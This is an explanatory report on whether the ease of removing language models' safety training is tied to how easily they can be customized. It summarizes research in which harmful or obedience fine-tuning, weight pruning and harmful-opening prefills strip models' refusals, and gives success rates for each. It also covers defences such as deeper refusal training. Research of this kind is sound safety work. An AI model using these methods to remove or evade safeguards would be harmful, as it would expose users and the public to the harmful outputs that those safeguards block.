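# Whether shallow safety and easy customizability are two sides of one property

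## Fine-tuning, safety training and the claim that links them

Shallow safety and easy customizability are two properties of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's safety is shallow when a small change to the model can stop it from refusing harmful requests. A model is easy to customize when a developer can fit it to a new job, such as tutoring schoolchildren or sorting a company's mail, with little data and little computation. Brief further training on a small set of examples exposes both properties. They may be the same property seen from two sides. If so, nobody could make a model's safety hard to remove without also making the model hard to adapt, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download would have to choose between the two. If the properties merely tend to occur together, a better method might make a model's safety hard to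 remove while keeping the model easy to adapt.

### How a model gets its abilities and its refusals

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers build it in stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. Developers reduce it using a method called gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming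 languages and, because the text contains it, a good deal of dangerous information.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with three more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on written examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and then usually on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using those judgements. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or steer the conversation elsewhere.

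Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights from Φ to Φ + ΔΦ, and ΔΦ accounts for the whole effect of the customization. The training steps are the same whatever the examples are for, whether they are a thousand medical questions or a thousand requests for malware.

In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed that a change described by far fewer numbers can be enough to teach a model a useful new skill. The method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA writes the change to such a table W as the product of two thin tables, B and A. The customized model computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A.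 A square table with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-two change to it, in which B has two columns and A has two rows, takes about 49,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for a table of that size in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. In one set-up, the file that stores a customization of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Across their tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

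### The 2023 finding

Researchers worried about cheap adaptation before there was evidence on chatbots. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) pointed out that large pre-trained models cut the cost of building harmful and beneficial systems "indiscriminately". The experiment that started the current debate came a year later. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little fine-tuning it took to undo the safety training of two leading models at the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

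The researchers fine-tuned both models on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 different harmful instructions from categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses with the worst grade. They repeated the test after fine-tuning on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, and again after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

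| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

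Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service. For Llama, it took five steps of gradient descent, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions of data points. The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were not among the ten examples, so they had not simply memorized the answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They also linked this to customizability, observing that the ability to learn from a few examples is an advantage that malicious users can turn into a weakness.

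The last two rows of the table are in some ways more puzzling, since nobody was attacking the model. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without choosing between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old behaviour as they learn new behaviour. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model trained on examples in which the answer always complies will comply more. Forgetting looks like a general consequence of adaptability, whereas the second explanation attributes the problem to the dataset, so adding some refusals ought to fix it. When the researchers mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. A better set of safety examples might have lowered it further.

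Newer models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Ten safety examples were then enough to restore refusals. This shows that safety can be added as easily as it can be removed, and suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the ability to recognize a harmful request.

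The 75% is not a reliable guide to what an ordinary customer will see. The same fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged the model generally and not just its refusals. When LoRA replaced full fine-tuning, 100 examples barely changed the MMLU score and left the rate of harmful answers at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised that rate to 44.8%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results from 3,000 randomly chosen Dolly examples. On a different set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a Llama model. Harmless fine-tuning does weaken safety, but how much depends heavily on how it is done. Guo and colleagues also note that they tested only mid-sized models and cannot say whether the largest ones behave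 the same way.

### Who is doing the fine-tuning

The same loss of refusals poses different problems depending on who caused it and who controls the training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental changes from malicious ones, and services that fine-tune on a customer's behalf from models that anyone can download. These distinctions produce three situations that recur in nearly all the research.

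An honest user may remove a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who turns a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the safety training it came with, and never checks whether it survived. This developer would gladly keep the safeguards but needs a fine-tuning method that preserves them, and will use any such method that is not too much trouble.

When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data and the company runs the training. Some customers will be hostile, but the company keeps the weights. It can screen the data, add its own safety examples, and test the result before anyone uses it. Each of these measures can fail. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and the screening on the fine-tuning service stopped none of their training runs. Mixing 100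 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones helped much more, cutting the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Still, the provider can intervene at many points, and it can protect a fragile model with safeguards outside the model.

Developers have no such options when someone deliberately tampers with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The attacker picks the data, the method and the number of attempts, and nobody can recall the weights. Hossain and colleagues observe that only defences built in before release still work here, and in their tests tampering broke the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models while leaving most of their abilities intact. Tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, therefore has to be built into the same weights that honest users want to adjust. The link between safety and customizability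 matters most in this situation, because an accidental loss of safety or a leaky service can be remedied even if the two properties are inseparable in the model.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that safety is fragile because models are adaptable can mean different things. The weakest version is the common-cause claim, which says that one fact about pre-trained models explains both the fragility and the adaptability. Pre-training leaves a model in a state where small changes to the weights produce large changes in behaviour, welcome or unwelcome. Henderson and Qi claim roughly this much in their remarks, and they leave open whether anything can be done about it.

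Two findings would count against a common cause. One is that, across many models, those that learn harmless tasks fastest are no easier to strip of their safety than the rest. The other is that the loss of safety has a cause unrelated to adaptability. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations of fragility, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. That would be a defect of current safety training, which developers might be able to repair without making the model less adaptable.

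The trade-off claim is about engineering. It holds that, with available methods, making a model more tamper-resistant sacrifices some trainability, which is how well the model can still be fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Because the claim depends on the methods available, it could become false as they change. A single method would overturn it if that method made harmful fine-tuning much harder, withstood attacks by people other than its inventors, and left harmless fine-tuning as quick and effective as before.

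Much of what passes for evidence of this trade-off measures something related but different. Bach and colleagues found that the training examples which preserved safety best lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with a more middling choice. That result describes a choice facing an honest user who selects data, not a property of a hardened model. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits for the same kind of user, who fine-tunes for capability while trying to keep safety. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of making a model forget hazardous biology. The one that best withstood tampering left a model that scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, where the original had scored 0.78.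 That is a large loss of present ability, but a model could be poor at conversation and quick to learn, or the reverse, so trainability needs its own test.

Under the identity claim, which is the strongest, shallow safety and easy customizability are one property, and neither can change without the other. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this claim in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, where they call the fragility of safety "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent on curved manifolds". Yet they also hope that their results will lead to better protective methods, which would be odd if protecting a model always meant that nobody could adapt it.

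The identity claim is the easiest of the three to refute because a single dependable case in which the two properties separate would disprove it. Henderson and colleagues reported a small case in 2022, a modest language model trained so that it largely failed to learn to identify people's gender but could still learn to classify their professions. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) reports larger models that remain trainable on legitimate tasks but become useless under heavy harmful fine-tuning. If results like these hold up, the identity claim is false as stated. They may well not, since most of the defences that Hossain and colleagues re-tested failed against stronger attacks than their inventors had tried.

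The claims also differ in what they imply. If shallow safety and easy customizability are one property, then they have a common cause and there is a trade-off between safety and customizability. A common cause alone does not imply a trade-off, because a developer might find a way to block only the harmful changes. A trade-off could also exist without a common cause, because today's tools are too imprecise to block harmful changes without blocking useful ones.

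### Curvature

Arguments for the strong reading rely on the shape of the loss, specifically its curvature. If a model has a single weight, its loss can be plotted as a curve against that weight, and a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the curve. Curvature is how sharply the valley bends there, so a narrow valley has higher curvature than a broad one. Moving the weight a small distance d from the bottom raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. If h is 200, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 1. If h is 2, the same move raises it by only 0.01.

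A real model has billions of weights, so they can change in a vast number of directions, each with its own curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that records these curvatures. Springer and colleagues, who use a closely related matrix, picture safety as sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. A change to the weights would then harm safety only to the extent that it moved them in the sharply curved directions.

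Curvature also affects how fast a model learns. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step of gradient descent can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss, so the steps have to be short, and short steps make slow progress wherever the loss is flat. This is why curvature appears in explanations of both fragile safety and easy customization. However, the loss on refusals and the loss on a new task are different functions of the same weights, and one can be steep where the other is flat. The identity claim holds only if something links the shapes of the two functions.

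## What "shallow safety" means

Researchers call safety shallow for several different reasons, often without distinguishing them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists four in one paragraph: ten examples can undo safety training, the training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, safety depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons, and refusal can depend on one direction in the model's internal activity. The first reason concerns how much data it takes to undo safety training, the second concerns which part of the answer the training changes, and the last two concern where safety is located inside the model. Safety could be shallow by one of these measures and deep by another, and they aren't all equally relevant to whether shallow safety and customizability are one property.

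### The first few tokens

The best-known sense comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety shallow when safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. To measure this, they compared two safety-trained models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models, which had only been pre-trained. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments. At every position in an answer, they gave each safety-trained model and its base model the text so far and compared their probabilities for the next token.

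The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the safety-trained model gives a token v the probability P(v) and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence is the sum of P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. For both pairs it was high at the first few tokens and much lower after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as its base model did.

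The opening words have this much influence because the rest of an answer tends to follow from them. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base Llama model to begin with "I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology reduced it to 2.1%. The base model had no safety training, but it had learned from its pretraining text how answers that start this way usually continue. Conversely, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

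Later models show the same pattern, though the difference does not vanish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the divergence between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 roughly twenty tokens later. Most of the tokens it lists as favoured more by the base model are punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, so a difference in probabilities is not always a difference in safety.

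The change also doesn't have to be at the very beginning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before it answers. In that model, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announces the decision, and then faded. The first few tokens matter in an ordinary chatbot because that is where it commits to refusing or complying.

### Why training changes so little after the opening

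Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the answers the model is trained on. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer, so the model never learns to stop partway through one and refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

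Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason. A language model computes next-token probabilities from a score for each token. If the right token has probability p, its loss is −log p, and gradient descent raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. Then 1 − p is 0.98. If the text so far reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.99, so 1 − p is only 0.01. Training on the later words of a refusal therefore changes the model little, because their probabilities are already high.

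The formal argument starts from a property called autoregressive consistency. For any ε, however small, there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. This property implies the first proposition, that after that position the gradient of the token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. With ε at 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C. A second proposition extends the result to two common kinds of safety training: imitation of example refusals, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In both, the early tokens supply most of the gradient. A theorem extends this from one training step to many. Since each step leaves the later tokens nearly as predictable as before, the next step also has little effect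 on them.

The assumption is stronger than the evidence for it. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the push is half its maximum, which is weaker but not negligible. The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits in advance how far training can move the weights. The theorem therefore explains why safety training starts out shallow better than why it would stay shallow over a long run.

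Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the training objective. The expected harm after t tokens is the harm of the answer averaged over all the ways the model might finish it. Young proves that the training gradient at position t is the covariance between this expected harm and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. If the first five tokens settle whether the answer will be harmful, the choice of the tenth token does not change the expected harm, so the gradient there is zero. Young calls the point where the outcome is settled the harm horizon. More data or longer training would not help, because a model that changes only up to the horizon is already optimal for the objective.

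In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so training on the opening also changes later tokens. Young proves that such changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm, which fits the punctuation and line breaks that Bach and colleagues found. But when they pushed the safety-trained model's probabilities further from the base model's throughout the answer, harmful continuations after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, which fits Young's result less well. So at least some of the difference past the opening seems to bear on safety.

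Bach and colleagues offer an informal and much broader explanation. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that shape it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term. If this explanation were complete, any skill learned by fine-tuning would be as shallow as refusal. Lyu's account predicts shallow learning only where the base model can already complete a response once it has started. Refusal meets this condition because pre-training had taught the model nearly everything a refusal requires except when to start one.

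### Teaching a model to turn back

Fine-tuning on harmful examples has its largest effect on the same few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradient was largest at the start of the answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and to 87.9% after six.

They saw a similar concentration with harmless data, which suggests a third explanation for the accidental loss of safety, alongside forgetting and the pull of helpfulness. The chat model assigns very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a typical task dataset starts with the answer. This mismatch produces large early updates that may damage refusals as a side effect. Consistent with this, ten steps on a summarization dataset raised the harmfulness rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Gradually raising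 the learning rate over the first ten steps kept the harmfulness rate to 3.8%, and the model learned to summarize just as well. This did not protect against harmful examples, which still produced a harmfulness rate of 89.4%.

If safety fails because it is only a few tokens deep, deeper safety should survive fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse at once half the time, and otherwise to break off and refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in everyday instructions with the model's own earlier answers.

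The divergence from the base model now stayed much higher at later tokens. Harmful content after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after a 40-token opening from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's general abilities barely moved. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and the deepened model on the same datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate, original | Harmfulness rate, deepened | Task score, original | Task score, deepened |
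|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | – | – |
| 100 obedience examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | – | – |
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 41.7 | 42.0 |

The deepened safety held up well when the model was trained on harmless data, and the model learned all three tasks as well as the original did. This counts against any simple version of the claim that shallow safety and easy customizability are one property, at least when the damage to safety is accidental. The deepened safety hindered deliberate attacks only modestly, and an attacker with 100 examples still obtained harmful answers to more than half the instructions.

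It is also hard to tell whether depth made the difference, because the deepened model had received more safety training. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this for harmful openings by giving the same model extra training on ordinary refusals. After a 25-token harmful opening, it still produced harmful content 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained to turn back from such openings. The fine-tuning results in the table have no such control.

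Deeper safety training did not fully protect a model, even against harmful text in its own answer. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a passage of harmful text partway through a refusal, the model trained to turn back from harmful openings followed it in 18.4% to 34.3% of cases, depending on the length of the passage. Training on such interruptions cut this to between 2.7% and 5.9%. On this evidence, it helps to train models to turn back from harmful text wherever it begins.

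Bach and colleagues tried another way to extend safety to later tokens, by suppressing the tokens that the base model still favoured. After fine-tuning on harmless data, their version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 12.3% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary version. They did not test fine-tuning on harmful data, so their results don't show whether a deeper refusal can withstand deliberate attempts to remove it.

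Young proposes penalizing the model for failing to turn back from a harmful answer, which would create a training signal at every position. The theory implies that the more evenly this penalty covers a long answer, the further the model has to move from its base model. Young suggests that fluency or knowledge may suffer, but the theory does not address trainability.

### A small share of the weights

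Safety can also be shallow in the sense that it depends on a small part of the model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama-2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful requests and to giving ordinary answers, then set to zero the weights that were important only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, the simple components that add up to each of the model's matrices, had a similar effect.

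The 3% is only the part of the model's safety that doesn't overlap with its other abilities. When the researchers instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, regardless of what else those weights did, safety collapsed, but general accuracy also fell, to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request to refuse it, and that part of safety overlaps with everything else the model can do.

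Freezing the weights most important for safety gave little protection beyond very small amounts of fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. With 67% of weights frozen, fine-tuning on ten examples produced harmful answers 23% of the time, compared with 53% without freezing. With 100 examples, the rate was 89%, only slightly below the 94% without freezing. Fine-tuning had apparently bypassed the refusals in another way. Knowing where a behaviour resides is therefore little help in predicting how hard the behaviour is to override.

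Li and Kim (2026) propose a more general account, the superficial safety alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, safety training teaches the model an implicit two-way classification, to comply or to refuse, and a small fraction of neurons is enough to perform it. Several of the results above fit this account. A base model behaves safely when its answer is started with a few words of refusal, as if it had lacked only the decision to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads they examined (components that carry information between tokens) could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the best of these heads was a poor way to disable refusals. Many parts of the model seem to detect harm, but only a few seem to turn that detection into a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier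 can still detect harmfulness from a model's internal activity thousands of tokens into an answer, even after fine-tuning.

The hypothesis goes too far if it reduces all of safety to a switch. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular but notes that localized parts do not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Wei's finding of overlapping weights is another reason for caution. How localized the parts are also depends on the training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse, on closely matched data. In Llama 3.1, training the model to imitate example refusals left one attention head with the dominant effect on refusal, whereas training on preferences spread the effect thinly over other components. No method produced refusals that were at once spread out,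 harmless to general ability and correctable by small edits. This resembles a trade-off between robustness and adjustability, but the edits changed the model's activity while it ran, and the study did not measure how hard it would be to fine-tune the refusals away.

### The cost of undoing it

A model's safety can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another. In Qi's deepened model, safety extended far into the answer, but fine-tuning on 100 examples still removed most of it. Safety confined to the opening of an answer can survive fine-tuning if whoever runs the training uses a method that keeps the first few tokens from changing much. Wei and colleagues protected the weights that safety seemed to depend on, but it was still easy to remove. A model can also still internally represent a text as harmful while writing it.

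In this report, a model's safety is shallow if a little fine-tuning is enough to make it comply with harmful requests. Customizability also depends on how much fine-tuning a change in behavior takes, so we can compare the two for the same model and training method. Depth in tokens and concentration in weights are only possible explanations for how much fine-tuning is needed.

The amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behavior can be measured by the number of examples, the number of training steps or the distance the weights move. These measures can disagree, since a few examples repeated many times can move the weights a long way. A fair comparison would fix a target, such as compliance with half of all harmful requests, and measure how much of each is needed to reach it, then do the same for a harmless task. Qi's table instead holds the data fixed and reports the resulting harmfulness,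 so a rate of 55.2% instead of 88.9% could mean that an attacker needs far more examples or only a few more.

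## What makes a model easy to customize

Customizability is well defined only for a given model, task and target score. If two models are trained on school mathematics, the more customizable one needs less training to reach, say, 70% correct. Less training can mean fewer examples, changed weights, training steps or bits of added information. Customizing a model can also damage its existing abilities, so a full comparison has to include that loss.

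### What to count

The number of examples needed matters most to a customer who has to write them. The number of changed weights determines how much storage each customization needs. LoRA greatly reduced the number of changed weights without reducing the number of examples needed.

The number of training steps determines how much computing a customization takes, but steps vary in size. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. They compared runs that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data and found that those with higher learning rates had lost more of the model's general abilities. Faster customization can therefore do more damage.

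To measure such damage fairly, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the same starting model many times with different settings. Each run yields two losses, one on the new task and one on ordinary pre-training text. The best combinations form a frontier, which the paper calls the learning–forgetting trade-off. One starting model is better than another if it has forgotten less at the same loss on the new task.

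### A few hundred numbers

By 2020, developers were fine-tuning models with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples, and it was unclear why this worked so well. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), an early paper on the question, tested whether the training needed the freedom to adjust all those weights independently.

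They froze the model's D original weights, θ₀, and gave the training program only d adjustable numbers, z, all starting at zero. A fixed random rule P spread those few numbers over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Training could then move the model only within a small, randomly chosen slice of the possible settings. The researchers repeated this with different values of d to find d₉₀, the smallest value that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%. They used d₉₀ as their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

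RoBERTa-Large, a leading language model of the time, needed 207 numbers to learn MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to learn a similar test on pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that d₉₀ on six tasks fell steadily during pre-training, even though the pre-training never used those tasks. Across a range of published models, larger ones generally had lower d₉₀.

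"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets pre-training as a kind of compression, in which a better model needs a shorter description of what remains to be learned. Anyone who already has the original model and the random rule can store the MRPC customization in less than a kilobyte.

The result measures only how many values need training, and finding those 207 values still took a training set of about 3,700 sentence pairs. The target also depends on the model's own best score, so d₉₀ can be low for a model that never learns the task well. A random slice is a crude choice, so the true minimum is probably lower.

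### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means all post-training, of which safety training is only a part. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

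"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from community forums and 250 were written by hand or adapted from an existing collection of tasks. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and as those of Google's Bard in 58%. A version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples did worse than the one trained on 1,000. Teaching refusals also seemed to take few examples. With only 13 safety examples, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

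These results made the hypothesis popular, but they rested largely on which answers people preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/k), where D is the number of examples and k is a constant fitted to each model and task. If k were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. On such a curve, each added example helps less than the one before, but scores keep rising past the first thousand.

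They also sorted the models' errors by type and found that formatting errors had mostly stopped after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. In one comparison, they trained the same Llama-3 model on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions to judges, it chose the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. A judge that chooses well-presented wrong answers will make customization look easier than it is.

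Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance inside the model. They left all the internal layers of a base Llama-2 model alone and changed only its output layer, the final matrix that turns the model's internal activity into scores for the next token. They trained this layer to imitate the predictions of Llama-2-Chat. Whatever the base model gained in this way, they counted as superficial. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model:

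| Test | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| School mathematics solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new output layer reproduced all the measured safety but only 58% of the improvement in mathematics, averaged over two model sizes. In one example, the altered model set out a bakery bill in neat steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct total of 694. Chen and colleagues concluded that much of alignment is superficial, especially safety, but that reasoning needs changes deeper in the model.

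### Counting in bits

By this point researchers were using "superficial" for at least three findings: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that changing a few weights is enough, and that a well-chosen prompt is enough without any training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all three on one scale, the length of the shortest program that can perform the task.

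They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from the distribution. The task complexity at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

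C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of word problems on its own must include a working knowledge of English and arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. Now suppose the program can use a language model's weights, θ, which do not count towards its length. The conditional task complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ using θ. The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task.

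A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T, δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits is enough to bring it to score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that there are many complex tasks of practical interest to which a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how small b and how high δ must be, so they report the best score they could reach at each program length.

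No algorithm can compute these complexities in general, but any working program gives an upper limit, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best. Each consisted of a Python script and whatever it had to load, not counting standard software libraries. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model when they ran, and some contained the weights of an already trained LoRA add-on.

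The programs stored their prompts and examples compressed with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Examples that resemble what the model would have written therefore add very little to the program's size.

### Half a kilobyte of mathematics

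Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). Without customization, the pre-trained models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

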